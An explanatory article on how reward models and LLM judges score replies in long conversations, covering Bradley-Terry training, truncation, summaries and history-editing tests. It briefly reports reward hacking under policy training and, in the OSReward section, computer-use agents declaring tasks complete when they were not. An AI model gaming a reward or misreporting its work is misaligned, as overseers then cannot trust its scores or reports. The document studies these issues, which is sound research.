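# Reward model accuracy in long multi-turn conversations

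## How a reward model scores a reply in a conversation

A reward model scores a language model's replies. Developers train it on comparisons in which people, or sometimes other AI systems, have chosen the better of two replies, and then train the language model to produce replies that score highly. This procedure, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), became widely known with ChatGPT. For mathematics and code, developers now mostly use rewards from checks that a program can run, such as unit tests. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, argue that reward models trained on preferences remain valuable for open-ended work such as counselling and creative writing, where such checks are hard to write.

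Much open-ended work happens in conversation, where a reply can be good or bad because of something the user wrote dozens of messages earlier. Suppose a student begins by asking an assistant for answers of at most five sentences, then asks a series of history questions. The twentieth message asks why the Roman Republic collapsed, which invites a long answer. Reply A gives the main causes in four sentences and is adequate. Reply B runs to nine paragraphs, with dates and the views of rival historians, and breaks the student's rule. Someone who reads only the last question will probably pick B, even though the first message makes A the better reply. These replies form a history-dependent pair, which means that a reader cannot identify the better one without the history (everything in the conversation before the reply).

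### From messages to one sequence of tokens

Language models take in text as a single sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, so software called a chat template joins the messages of a conversation together. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide from a company that distributes open models, describes the input as a list of messages, each labeled with the role of user, assistant, or system. System messages contain standing instructions and usually come first. The template turns this list into one sequence and inserts special marker tokens that show who wrote each message or where it ends. These markers are conventions that differ even between Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B, which share the same base model, and a model that receives the wrong markers performs much worse. The *PLaMo 2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a format with one special separator token where OpenAI's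 ChatML format has two.

After this step, the student's rule is perhaps twenty tokens near the start of the sequence, about three thousand tokens before the reply. It has the same markers around it as the student's other nineteen messages, so the format doesn't indicate that this message still applies.

Papers count turns differently. *Amulet* (Ramnath, Mudgil and colleagues, 2025), a study of language models as judges of multi-turn conversations, calls every message a turn but measures a conversation's length by the user's messages alone. Some earlier work treats a user message and its answer as one turn. The student's conversation has forty messages including the reply, so one paper might report forty turns and another twenty.

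### Preference pairs and the Bradley-Terry model

The training data consists of preference pairs, each with two replies to the same conversation and a label for the better one. In a multi-turn pair, both replies follow the same history, so only the last assistant message differs. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), which presents a benchmark for reward models, lists human rankings, known correct answers and the judgments of other language models as possible sources of the labels.

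Write x for the history, y+ for the better reply, y− for the worse one and r(x, y) for the score. The usual way to turn two scores into a probability is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 as a general method for paired comparisons. Nathan Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, starts from the assumption that every item has a hidden positive strength p, and that item i beats item j with probability p_i / (p_i + p_j). If each strength equals e^r for some score r, dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by the strength of the better reply gives:

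P(y+ preferred to y− | x) = σ(r(x, y+) − r(x, y−))

Here σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the model to make the labelled choices as probable as possible, which is the same as minimising this loss over all pairs:

loss = −log σ(r(x, y+) − r(x, y−))

Suppose a half-trained model scores reply A at 1.0 and reply B at 2.0, but A is the better reply. A's score minus B's is −1, so the model gives a probability of 0.27 that A is better, and the loss is 1.31. If training swaps the two scores, the probability rises to 0.73 and the loss falls to 0.31. Equal scores would give a loss of log 2 (about 0.69), and the loss approaches zero as the better reply's score rises further above the other's.

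The probability and the loss depend only on the difference between the two scores, so adding 10 to both changes neither. *OR Else* (2026), a paper on policy training, concludes that the data never determine where zero lies on the scale. Because the two replies in a pair share a history, a model could add one constant to every score in the student's conversation and a different constant in another conversation without changing the training loss. A score of 2.0 therefore means little until it is compared with the score of another reply to the same history.

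### Scalar reward models

A scalar reward model outputs one number per reply. Developers build one by adding a small layer, the head, to an existing language model to produce the number. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) describes a large reward model built by adding a linear layer to Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, an open model with 72 billion parameters, and training it with the Bradley-Terry objective.

The chat template first joins the history and one of the two replies into a single sequence. The language model then computes a hidden state for every token, which is a long list of numbers that can depend only on that token and earlier ones. The head converts the hidden state of the last real token, often an end-of-sequence marker, into the score. The other reply goes through the same steps separately, and the one with the higher score is the preferred reply. The five-sentence rule can therefore affect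 the result only if it is in the input and the model carries information about it into the final hidden state. The small reward model in *OR Else* takes at most 512 tokens of history and reply together, so the student's conversation would not fit.

*Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (Nikulkov, 2026) measured how much a reward model's accuracy depends on where in the reply its score is read. Nikulkov trained standard scalar reward models from seven base models. Scores read at the end of the reply identified the better of two replies in 84% to 94% of cases, but scores read halfway through did so in only 48% to 60%, close to chance. Half a reply contains less evidence than a whole one, which could explain some of the drop. But when Nikulkov added training terms that tie the earlier scores to the final one, halfway accuracy rose to between 58% and 89%, and accuracy at the end hardly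 changed. Much of the evidence was therefore available by the halfway point, but standard training had not trained the models to reflect it in their scores there.

A scalar reward model scores one reply at a time, so the order of two replies cannot affect their scores, as Ramnath and colleagues point out. Some designs lack this advantage, such as the reward model in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (2025), which takes the user's last message followed by both replies.

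### Generative judges

A generative judge is a language model that writes a verdict. Its prompt contains instructions, the conversation and one or more replies. *Small Reward Models via Backward Inference* (Wang, Brahman and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three forms of judge. A pointwise judge gives one reply a mark from 1 to 10, a pairwise judge chooses between replies A and B, and a listwise judge ranks several replies. The judge typically writes a short explanation and then the verdict, which a separate program extracts and converts into a number. *Reward Auditor* (2025) describes a finer-grained alternative that uses the log-probability of the verdict letter as the score.

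The wording of the prompt matters for a case like the student's. Lambert reprints a well-known prompt from MT-Bench, a chat evaluation, that tells the judge to choose the assistant that follows the user's instructions better and not to let the length of the replies influence the evaluation. These two instructions conflict for replies A and B, because the user's instructions were about length.

Sometimes the program can't find a verdict in the judge's output. The rules in *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark for judges, reject missing, ambiguous or conflicting decisions, unfilled templates, and any output above 10,000 characters. Wang and colleagues tested 13 models of up to 8 billion parameters as judges and could use, on average, 79% of the pointwise outputs, 69% of the listwise ones and 65% of the pairwise ones. The pairwise rate is lowest partly because every comparison among four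 replies had to parse and yield a single winner. Many of the failures came from ties, hedged answers or statements that the judge lacked the knowledge to decide, rather than from formatting. Tang, Ji and colleagues (2025) found in *LongRM* that judges frequently break the required format when the context is long.

Developers handle these failures differently. *MatrixReward* (2026) allows up to three attempts and, if a required verdict is still missing, gives the whole group of replies the same neutral reward. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) trains the judge to avoid them by giving an unparseable verdict a reward of −8 and a parseable one at least −6, so that even a badly wrong verdict earns more than an unparseable one.

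### Pairwise accuracy and the guessing baseline

The standard measure of a reward model is pairwise accuracy, the share of preference pairs in which it gives the higher score to the reply with the better label. In the notation above, following *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark of how reward models cope with diverse preferences:

accuracy = (number of pairs with r(x, y+) > r(x, y−)) / (number of pairs)

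When a test compares two replies, the reward model is correct if it scores the better one higher, by any margin, and guessing gives 50% accuracy. *RewardBench 2* places one correct reply among three wrong ones in most of its tests, which lowers the guessing rate to 25%. *LongRM* includes tasks that require ranking three or four replies, where guessing produces the right order 16.7% and 4.2% of the time, respectively.

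Ramnath and colleagues show a judge every pair of replies twice, once in each order, and count the pair as correct only if both verdicts are right. A judge that guesses at random scores 25%, and one that always picks the first reply scores zero. They test scalar reward models on each pair only once, so the same percentage is a better result for a judge than for a scalar model.

A judge can score below chance because some of its verdicts can't be parsed, so a score below chance doesn't show that it ranks replies the wrong way round. Wang and colleagues' pairwise judges averaged 19.7% on *RewardBench 2* questions where guessing gives 25%. Accuracy was 32.9% among the outputs that could be parsed, though these may well come from the easier questions.

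### How the score trains a policy

The policy is the language model that developers train against the reward. Baldo and colleagues train it with a variant of Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common method. For each conversation history, the policy writes a group of replies, sixteen in their runs, and the reward model scores them. A reply's advantage is its score minus the group's average. The update makes replies with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. The arbitrary zero of the reward scale has no effect here either, because the method uses only score differences within one history.

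If the two replies to the student made up the whole group, with scores of 1.0 for A and 2.0 for B, the average would be 1.5 and the advantages −0.5 and +0.5. The update would then push the policy towards writing nine paragraphs for a student who asked for five sentences. Over many updates, such errors can lead to reward hacking, where the score keeps rising while the replies stop improving or get worse.

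In that example, the policy writes a single reply to a fixed history. Baldo and colleagues also ran a multi-turn version, in which the policy talks to a simulated patient for up to four replies. The reward model scores each reply given the conversation up to that point, and the average of those scores is the reward for the whole exchange.

### Tokens, turns and distance

A conversation can be long in tokens, in turns, or in the distance between a reply and the text that decides the reply's quality, and these can vary separately. A user who pastes in a 300-page contract and asks one question produces more than 100,000 tokens in a single message. The student's conversation has twenty user messages but only about three thousand tokens. It is difficult because nearly the whole history separates the reply from the rule that decides its quality. If the student had repeated the rule in the twentieth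 message, that distance would have shrunk to almost nothing, while the number of tokens and turns would hardly have changed.

*Catching One in Five* (2026) provides some evidence from practice that distance matters. It examines a judge that checks the records of agents handling customer orders. The judge's recall, the share of real faults it catches, falls as the context needed to spot a fault widens from one turn to the whole session. A Vietnamese reply in an English session is obvious immediately, but a reference to a stale proposal can be spotted only by comparing the agent's message with earlier ones. However, the judge scored one turn at a time, so this set-up may explain the misses as much as distance does.

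Studies of accuracy vary different kinds of length. Tang and colleagues vary tokens, from under 1,000 to 128,000, in tasks that pair a question with a long reference text, so their results do not isolate the effect of turns. Ramnath and colleagues vary turns by comparing conversations that have at least four user messages to the subset that has at least seven. They do not hold the number of tokens fixed or track where the decisive text appears. Ivry and Watanabe (2026), in *LALM-as-a-Judge*, come closest to varying distance alone. They take spoken dialogues of three to ten turns and replace one turn with an unsafe version, varying which turn they replace and keeping the rest of the dialogue the same. However, their judges rate the safety of a whole dialogue and do not choose between two replies. *Catching One in Five* also varies distance, through the type of fault, but the number of tokens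 and turns in its agent records can change as well.

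## How long conversations are cut or summarized before scoring

Every reward model has a maximum input length in tokens, set by its design or training configuration. When a conversation and reply together exceed this limit, software must shorten the text or leave the example out. This normally happens before the model runs, and the score for a shortened text looks like any other.

The table compares the methods on the student's conversation. Suppose the twenty user messages have 36 tokens each and the nineteen earlier answers have 120 each. The history then has 720 + 2,280 = 3,000 tokens, and one exchange (a user message and its answer) has 156. Reply A (four sentences) adds 100 tokens and reply B (nine paragraphs) adds 900, so the full sequences have 3,100 and 3,900 tokens. The first three rows apply a limit of 1,024 tokens, the default that Hugging Face's *Reward Modeling* documents for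 its training library, TRL. The other rows shorten the history by a fixed procedure.

| Method | History tokens with reply A | History tokens with reply B | Five-sentence rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut from the start | 924 | 124 | lost |
| Cut from the end | 1,024, but no reply | 1,024, but no reply | kept |
| Discard long pairs | pair removed | pair removed | pair removed |
| Window of five exchanges | 816 | 816 | lost |
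| One-sentence summaries of old answers | 1,176 | 1,176 | kept |
| Retrieval of three exchanges | 504 | 504 | probably lost |

### Cutting from the start or from the end

Cutting from the start keeps the most recent text but removes the system message first, if there is one, and the student's rule soon after. Reply A leaves room for the last question, five whole exchanges and most of another answer. Reply B is so long that only the question and the last 88 tokens of the previous answer remain.

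The two replies therefore no longer follow the same history. The Bradley-Terry loss cancels any amount that a shared history adds to both scores, but here 800 tokens of history appear in only one of the sequences, so their effect remains in the loss. A developer can avoid this by cutting both histories to the same 124 tokens, but reply A then loses most of its context too.

Cutting from the end keeps the rule but removes the replies being compared. The first 1,024 tokens of both sequences contain the same six exchanges and part of a seventh, so the model gives both the same score. Training cannot reduce the loss on this pair because any change to the model changes both scores equally. In a test of pairwise accuracy, the tie would count as an error.

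If the limit falls between the two lengths, for example at 3,500 tokens, reply A fits, but reply B loses its last 400 tokens and ends after the fifth of its nine paragraphs. The head then computes B's score in the middle of the reply, where Nikulkov found that standard reward models rank replies at close to chance.

Most training libraries cut from the end. In *Remove truncation_mode from DPO*, TRL developer albertvillanova (2026) proposed making this the only option in TRL's trainer for direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. In the discussion, another developer, qgallouedec, compared other libraries. Torchtune cuts from the end by default but can cut from the start, and LLaMA-Factory mostly keeps the beginning. OpenRLHF leaves the cut to the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, and then forces the last token to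 be an end-of-sequence marker. This marker can make a shortened reply look finished. Axolotl drops pairs that are too long. The developers kept the `truncation_mode` option and agreed that a mode for dropping long examples would be useful.

That comparison covers DPO and supervised fine-tuning, where cutting from the end does less harm than to a scalar reward model. DPO uses the probability of every token in a reply, so the remaining tokens still contribute when the ending is cut, whereas a scalar reward model reads a single score at the last position. Neither DPO nor the reward model learns anything from a pair when the history alone fills the limit. TRL once had separate limits for the prompt and the reply in DPO. According to a copy of its documentation on Mintlify, it now has one limit for both, and users must shorten long prompts beforehand.

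The chip maker Cerebras documents that its training software protects the reply by shortening the prompt first, from either end, and skips the sequence if there is too little text it may remove. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, reply B leaves room for 124 tokens of history. Keeping the end of the prompt preserves the question about the Roman Republic but drops the rule, and keeping the start does the opposite. The two messages total only 72 tokens, so they would fit together, but cutting from only one end can't keep both.

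### Discarding long examples

TRL's reward trainer removes a pair, rather than shortening it, if either sequence exceeds the length limit. The default limit is 1,024 tokens, so the trainer drops the student's pair and every other conversation of that length from the training data. Setting the limit to "None" turns the filter off.

Whether the filter removes a pair depends on the length of the replies as well as the history. At 3,500 tokens it would still remove the student's pair, because reply B takes one sequence over the limit. If reply B had been as short as reply A, the pair would have stayed. Close to the limit, the filter therefore removes pairs that could teach a model that a longer reply can be worse.

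Discarding conversations over the limit ensures that no remaining label depends on text the model does not receive. However, a model trained at the default limit has never received more than 1,024 tokens, so its training does not show whether its scores are accurate at 3,100. Developers can raise the limit and train on longer inputs, but this requires more memory and computation.

A similar filter can apply to the policy's training data. The reinforcement learning library verl has code that removes prompts above a set length before policy training starts. In that case, neither the policy nor the reward model is trained on the longest conversations, which may first come from users.

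### Windows, summaries and retrieval

A sliding window keeps a fixed amount of recent conversation and moves forward with every message. With a window of five exchanges plus the latest message, the five-sentence rule is in the input for the student's first six messages and missing for the other fourteen. If a developer averaged the scores over the whole conversation, as Baldo and colleagues did with their simulated patients, only six of the twenty scores used to train the policy could reflect the rule. Always keeping the first message in the window would add 36 tokens to the input and preserve this rule, but not one that the student gave in the eighth message.

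*SEQUOR* (Canaverde, Alves and colleagues, 2026) uses a sliding window in a benchmark of 1,400 simulated conversations, each with 50 user messages. When the history exceeds the context limit of the model writing the replies, the window drops the oldest messages. The judge doesn't need earlier messages because its prompt contains the rule that applies at the turn being judged.

Summaries keep something from every part of the conversation. In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) tested a version that leaves all user messages unchanged and replaces each earlier answer with one sentence. If each sentence has 24 tokens, the student's history shrinks from 3,000 tokens to 720 + 456 = 1,176, and the rule stays word for word because it was in a user message. But the history is still above 1,024 tokens, and reply B brings it to 2,076.

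A single summary of the whole conversation would be much shorter, perhaps 150 tokens, but its author must decide what to leave out. "The student is working through Roman history and has asked about Sulla and Caesar" is a fair summary, but it omits the rule. The reward model would then score reply B without any sign that the student had wanted something shorter. The benchmark MemoryRewardBench tests how well judges can tell whether a summary has kept the right facts.

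Retrieval selects a few earlier exchanges that seem relevant to the latest message, often by comparing embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. Three exchanges and the last question come to 504 tokens. For a question about the collapse of the Roman Republic, a search would probably return the exchanges on Sulla and Caesar. The rule about sentences applies to every answer, but a search by topic is likely to miss it because it has nothing to do with Rome. Huang and colleagues note that some memory tools for agents store standing constraints in a separate file. Doing the same for a reward model could give it the rule in about 20 tokens.

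### Labels that depend on missing text

Annotators usually read more than a shortened input contains. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), a report on eight open scalar reward models, compared three ways of labelling preference pairs. In the simplest, annotators saw only the conversation history and the two replies, and their labels raised the reward model's average benchmark score by 0.4 points. Adding notes on what the user wanted increased the gain to 1.1 points, and a full protocol with search engines and other tools increased it to 3.2. But even a careful label based on the student's first message can teach the model to apply the rule only if the model's input includes that message.

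Write h for the full history and w for the part that remains after shortening. Many different histories can leave the same w. A model that receives only w cannot tell them apart, so the best prediction it can learn is an average over them:

P(A preferred | w) = average of P(A preferred | h) over all histories h that leave w

Suppose that many conversations look like the student's after cutting. In one fifth of them, the user had begun by asking for short answers, and annotators always chose the short reply. In the rest, the user had made no such request, and annotators chose the long reply 70% of the time. The short reply therefore wins in 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 44% of all pairs. The best-fitting score difference (short minus long) is log(0.44 / 0.56), about −0.24, so the model scores the long reply slightly higher in every conversation. Its accuracy is 56% overall and zero on the pairs where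 the user had asked for short answers. With full histories, a model could reach 100% on those pairs and 76% overall.

If three fifths of the users had asked for short answers, the short reply would win in 72% of pairs, and the model would favour short replies even for users who had never asked for them. In both cases, the annotators applied a rule from the conversation, but the model learned a general preference about length because length was the only feature of its input that correlated with the label.

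The loss is smaller if the remaining text reflects what was cut. A window with five earlier answers, none longer than five sentences, suggests that the user wants short answers, and a reward model could learn to favour replies that resemble earlier ones. But this works only while the earlier answers follow the user's rule. When Canaverde and colleagues gave models a single rule in the first message, the share of replies that followed it fell by 26% on average between the first turn and the fiftieth. Late in a conversation, the answers in the window may break the rule, and a reward model that favours similar replies would then favour ones that break it too.

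### Documented limits

Published token limits differ by a factor of about thirty. The reward model in *OR Else* is at the low end, with 512 tokens. Liu and colleagues trained all their models with a maximum of 16,000 tokens, enough to fit the student's conversation four times, because this length covers the majority of their examples without truncation. This explanation doesn't specify how large the majority is, or whether they truncated the remaining examples or dropped them.

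The example command for training a reward model in OpenRLHF's *Supervised & Preference Training (SFT / RM / DPO)* sets a maximum of 8,192 tokens but doesn't specify what happens to longer pairs. qgallouedec's comparison suggests that the tokenizer would cut them, but it covered OpenRLHF trainers other than the one for reward models.

Limits can also differ between parts of the same system. OpenRLHF's *RL Training Guide* again uses 8,192 tokens in its example reward model server, but its policy training example allows 74,240, of which up to 64,000 can be newly generated. The policy example trains on mathematics problems and uses a program to check the answers, so no reward model scores these sequences. If a developer kept the policy's settings and switched to the reward model server, the policy could generate far more text than the server is set to accept.

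Some software rejects long prompts. The default settings in nano-verl's *Config Explanation*, dated June 2025, allow 512 tokens for the prompt, leave the filter for long prompts off and set truncation to "error". With these settings, the student's 3,000-token history would stop the run with an error message. This is inconvenient, but unlike a silent cut, it alerts the developer to the problem.

In 2024, Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* listed no default limit for reward models. By April 2025, Hugging Face had introduced the present default and filter. Older reward-model code on GitVerse joined the prompt, the reply and an end marker before truncating the whole string, so the reply could be cut off if the prompt was long. Two teams that started with the same preference data could therefore have had different training sets, depending on their library and its version.

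### What judges lose without the text of an agent's record

The best measurement of what judges lose when part of the history is missing comes from agents that operate computers. *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,019 records of these agents using websites, phones and desktop computers, some of them 100 steps long. Human annotators judged whether each agent had completed its task, and 27 models that can read images did the same. The standard input includes the text of the agent's reasoning and actions at every step, but only the last five screenshots.

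Sun and colleagues then changed one part of the input at a time. Removing the text lowered accuracy by 7.2 points on average, and by several times as much on websites, where the words an agent typed often reveal what it was trying to do. Removing it also reversed 22.7% of the verdicts, compared with 6% to 9% when the same judge was run twice on the same input with some randomness.

Each verdict is either success or failure, so a reversal makes a right verdict wrong or a wrong one right. A net loss of 7.2 points with 22.7% of verdicts reversed means that about 15% went from right to wrong and about 8% from wrong to right. The text therefore helped the judges about twice as often as it misled them.

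The agent's reasoning seems to be the more doubtful part. When the researchers removed the reasoning and kept the actions, accuracy fell by only 1.8 points, but 11.6% of verdicts changed, so roughly 7% became wrong and 5% became right. This fits the most common error in the study. Judges tended to believe agents that declared the job done, and two thirds of all mistakes were unfinished tasks accepted as successes.

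Giving judges fewer screenshots hardly affected accuracy, which moved by less than half a point when they received the last three, or the first one and the last two, instead of the last five. Varying the number from one to sixteen produced no trend. These changes still reversed 5% to 7% of individual verdicts, about as many as rerunning the judge does.

The experiment removed all the text, not just the oldest part, so it doesn't show how far back a judge needs to read. The judge also gave a verdict on a whole task rather than choosing between two replies.

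### What models lose when they write from shorter histories

Results differed for ordinary conversations. Huang and colleagues took real chatbot conversations from two public collections, WildChat and ShareLM, and had four models write replies, ranging from Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to GPT-5.2. Each model received the full history, the user's messages with the old answers blanked out, the user's messages with one-sentence summaries of the answers, only the last exchange, or no history. GPT-5 then compared each reply written from a shorter history with the one written from the full history.

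The summaries worked best and often beat the full history. The last exchange alone often matched the full history. Both used roughly an eighth of the text. Blanking out the old answers lowered quality modestly, and removing all the history lowered it a lot.

Many messages need little history. A language model classified 36.4% of users' messages as answerable without any earlier turn. In a separate count covering 150 conversations, 40% referred to nothing older than the previous exchange, while the other 60% did.

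Keeping old answers in the history can also cause errors. In 104 of 729 replies (about 14%), the researchers found that GPT-5.2 had carried over something unsuitable from an earlier answer. In a case from another model, a user received code for one method of analysis and then asked for a second method, and the new code kept a setting that belonged only to the first. When the researchers replaced the old answers with unrelated text of the same length, all 96 cases in the three most common categories disappeared, which shows that the content of the answers had caused these errors, not the length of the history.

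Huang and colleagues also trained a classifier to decide at each turn whether to include the old answers. This kept over 99% of the quality achieved with full histories but used 87% of the tokens, so it saved far fewer tokens than summarizing did.

### How both results can hold

The two studies removed different kinds of text. In a chat, the model can often do without an old answer or write it again. An agent's list of actions is evidence of what happened, and five screenshots from the end of a task cannot replace it. The most successful shortening method in the chat study also kept every user message, where rules like the student's are found. Only the versions that kept just the last exchange or no history would have dropped that rule.

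Averages over ordinary conversations are also a poor measure of rare cases. If one conversation in twenty contained a rule given many turns earlier, a method that always lost the rule would change the overall win rate by at most five points, but it would fail the users in those conversations at every turn where the rule mattered. History-dependent pairs are such cases, so a benchmark made up of them could show a large loss from a cut that seems harmless on average.

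Huang and colleagues shortened the history for the model that wrote the replies, while their main judge always read the full conversation. They report that this judge agreed with human annotators at least 90% of the time. Their results show that a model can often write a reply from less text that a judge with the full conversation rates as good, but not that a judge or a scalar reward model can recognise the better reply from less text. For example, if a policy received only the student's last exchange and wrote nine paragraphs, a judge with the full history could mark the reply down for breaking the rule, but a reward model given only that exchange could not detect the violation.

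The researchers worried that long old answers might distract the judge too, so they repeated the comparison with a judge that saw only the user's messages. This judge often rated the replies written without the old answers as highly as those written from the full history, whereas the main judge had found them modestly worse. The result therefore seems to depend on what the judge could read. The main judge may have noticed real faults that were invisible without the old answers, or the old answers may have biased it towards replies that resembled them. The comparison cannot show which explanation is right, and the two have opposite implications for how much history a reward model should receive.

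## Why a reward model can score a reply without using the conversation

A reward model can receive all 3,000 tokens of the student's history and still score the two replies almost as if the history weren't there. The training loss depends only on how well the model ranks the pairs, so it doesn't distinguish a model that applies the five-sentence rule from one that scores short answers higher. If length, tone, fluency and safety are enough to rank most of the training pairs correctly, a model that has learned only these features has a low loss, and learning to use the history lowers it only slightly.

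### Two parts of the score

The score can be written as a part that depends only on the reply plus a part that depends on the history and the reply together:

r(x, y) = u(y) + v(x, y)

A general preference for long, well-organised answers belongs in u. A penalty for writing nine paragraphs after a request for five sentences belongs in v. The formula omits anything that depends on the history alone, since it cancels between the two replies. The difference between two replies' scores splits in the same way:

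Δr = Δu + Δv

These equations don't determine u and v uniquely, since moving any function of the reply from u to v leaves the total unchanged. Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF*, therefore require that v favour neither reply on average. They choose Δu so that σ(Δr − Δu) averages one half over the histories that could have produced both replies, with each history weighted by how likely it was to produce them. A simple numerical search finds this value without training another model.

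Suppose a reward model scores reply B above reply A by 1 point after the five-sentence rule, by 2 points when the student sets no rule, and by 3 points when the student asks for detailed answers. If these histories are equally likely, Δu is 2 and Δv is −1, 0 and +1. The model has learned something about the rule, because Δv favors A after the rule and B when the student asks for detail. But Δu is twice the size of the largest Δv, so B scores higher under all three histories. A model's scores can therefore depend on the history even when it ranks every pair as it would without the history.

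### Why training favours the reply-only part

When the better reply leads by Δr, the gradient of the Bradley-Terry loss with respect to that lead has magnitude 1 − σ(Δr), which is 0.5 at a lead of zero and about 0.05 at a lead of 3 points. The gradient acts on the sum of u and v, so training can widen the lead by increasing either part. Once u has separated a pair by 3 points, training on that pair changes v very little, even if the history contains a good reason for the same preference.

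The push is much stronger when u favours the wrong reply, with a strength of 0.95 if that reply is 3 points ahead. The model can then reduce its loss by learning the rule in the history, by weakening its general preference for long replies, or by memorising the pair. Memorising is possible because, as Mao and colleagues point out, there are vastly more possible replies than training pairs, so different pairs typically contain different replies. A function of the reply alone can therefore fit almost any label, including one that an annotator based on the history.

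In *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) found signs of such memorisation in two collections of multi-turn conversations, PRISM and Community. They trained the same reward model of about a billion parameters on 25 overlapping subsets of each collection. Each pair of replies appeared in 20 of the subsets, so they could compare how well the models ranked it with and without having trained on it. On unseen pairs, the models did well when the better reply was longer or more complex. In PRISM, when the better reply was brief, sometimes a single word, the models tended to rank the pair correctly only after training on it.

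The student's pair resembles this last group. However, Verhoeven and colleagues did not alter any histories, so their results are associations. Some of the brief replies may have won because of a user's taste rather than an earlier message.

Preference data often contains shortcuts that let a reward model score a reply without using the conversation. *Data Checklist* (2024), a study of how to test datasets for such shortcuts, found that reply length partly predicts the label in two public collections, SHP and HH-helpful. Mao and colleagues exaggerated this pattern by building a version of SHP in which the longer reply was better in 80% of pairs. When they trained a small reward model on this data, Δu rose quickly for pairs in which the better reply was longer and fell for the others.

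They then trained the model first on pairs with a small or negative Δu, where its reply-only preference did not already favour the better reply. This raised average accuracy on RewardBench, a general benchmark for reward models, from 50.6% to 55.8%. With ordinary preference data and a larger 8-billion-parameter model, the same method raised it from 72% to 82%. Both gains suggest that the reply-only part had learned preferences that did not carry over to new prompts, but RewardBench does not measure history-dependent pairs separately.

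### How average accuracy hides the problem

Let p be the share of history-dependent pairs in a test, a_dep the accuracy on those pairs and a_other the accuracy on the rest. Then:

accuracy = p · a_dep + (1 − p) · a_other

For example, suppose p = 0.1, a_dep = 0.5 and a_other = 0.8. The total accuracy is then 0.05 + 0.72 = 0.77. Raising a_dep to 0.8, to match a_other, raises the total only to 0.80. A developer who saw only the totals would see a three-point improvement, although accuracy on the history-dependent pairs had risen by 30 points.

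Chance can easily hide an improvement of this size, because the standard error of an accuracy near 0.77 is about 1.3 points in a test of 1,000 pairs. The change would be clear if the developer reported the 100 history-dependent pairs separately, because accuracy on those pairs rises by 30 points, with a standard error of about 5.

The training loss gives an equally weak signal. Suppose the model's probabilities match its accuracy, so that it is 80% confident on ordinary pairs and 50% confident on history-dependent ones. The average loss is then 0.520. Raising accuracy and confidence on the history-dependent pairs to 80% would reduce it to 0.500, a drop of less than 4%.

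Setting a_dep to 0.5 assumes that the reply-only features are uninformative on history-dependent pairs, but they can also be misleading. If a test contained only pairs like the student's, where the longer reply looks better but breaks a rule, a model that ignored the history could score close to zero. With a_dep = 0, the total in the example would still be 0.72.

### Removing, swapping and editing the history

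A tester can check whether a model uses the history by changing it, keeping both replies fixed and seeing whether the model still scores the same reply higher. The simplest change is to remove everything before the last question. Without the five-sentence rule, reply B becomes the better answer to the question about the Roman Republic, so a model that had applied the rule should switch from A to B. The tester can also swap in the earlier exchanges of a different student who set no rule.

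Editing one early detail in the conversation gives the clearest result. If the tester changes "at most five sentences" to "at least five paragraphs", the correct choice changes from reply A to reply B, and almost everything else stays the same. A model that scores only the reply must make the same choice both times, so its accuracy is 50% however well it judges prose. It never gets both versions right, whereas random guessing would do so 25% of the time.

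Mao and colleagues tested QRM-Llama3-8B, an open reward model, on two datasets from its training. They replaced each prompt with random prompts from the same dataset and recalculated the difference in score between the original prompt's two replies. The differences stayed centred on their original values, which indicates that they depended mostly on the replies. The test doesn't show how often the model preferred the wrong reply, because both replies are usually off topic under a random prompt and there may be no correct preference.

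*Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) found that changing the prompt had a much larger effect on a different measure. For each prompt in HelpSteer, a dataset of rated replies, the researchers averaged the reward model's scores and the human ratings. The correlation between these averages across prompts was 0.40 to 0.58, depending on the model. It fell to between −0.03 and 0.15 when they replaced every prompt with the same generic instruction.

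The two results are compatible, because a new prompt can raise or lower the scores of all the replies together without changing their order. A reward model can therefore use the prompt to give a whole set of poor replies low scores, but make little use of it in ranking them. For pairwise accuracy, the useful measurement is how often a new prompt changes which reply scores higher.

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski's protocol also includes controls that would suit longer conversations. One replaces a prompt with others within 10% of its length, so that a change in length cannot explain a change in score. Another paraphrases the original prompt to show how much the scores move when the meaning stays the same. Both studies replaced the whole prompt, so a model could do well on their tests by reading only the last question. A test on conversations would need to keep the last question and replace only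 what comes before it.

Mao and colleagues also used edited prompts as training data. For each pair in a random half of SHP, they added a copy with the label reversed and an extra sentence at the end of the prompt. The sentence asked for the shortest possible response if the newly preferred reply was the shorter one, and for the longest possible response otherwise. The same two replies now appeared with opposite labels, so a model could predict both labels correctly only by using the prompt.

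With ordinary training, the reply-only part still dominated the model's score. The model averaged 46.4% accuracy on RewardBench, while a model trained on the original pairs alone averaged 52.0%. Training first on pairs with a small Δu raised the average to 51.6%. The decisive sentence came right before the reply, so its distance from the reply cannot explain why the model failed to use it. Training on examples whose labels depend on the prompt may therefore not be enough to make a model use the prompt.

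### Removed and altered questions in mathematics

More detailed removal and swap tests exist for reasoning problems. In *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) gave reward models solutions to mathematics problems and altered the questions. These models estimate whether a solution is correct, and they are trained on right-or-wrong labels rather than preference pairs.

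The researchers sampled 32 solutions per question and measured how much each score changed when they altered the question. Removing the question changed the scores least. Pairing solutions with the wrong question changed them more, and replacing the numbers in the question with random ones changed them most, especially on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems.

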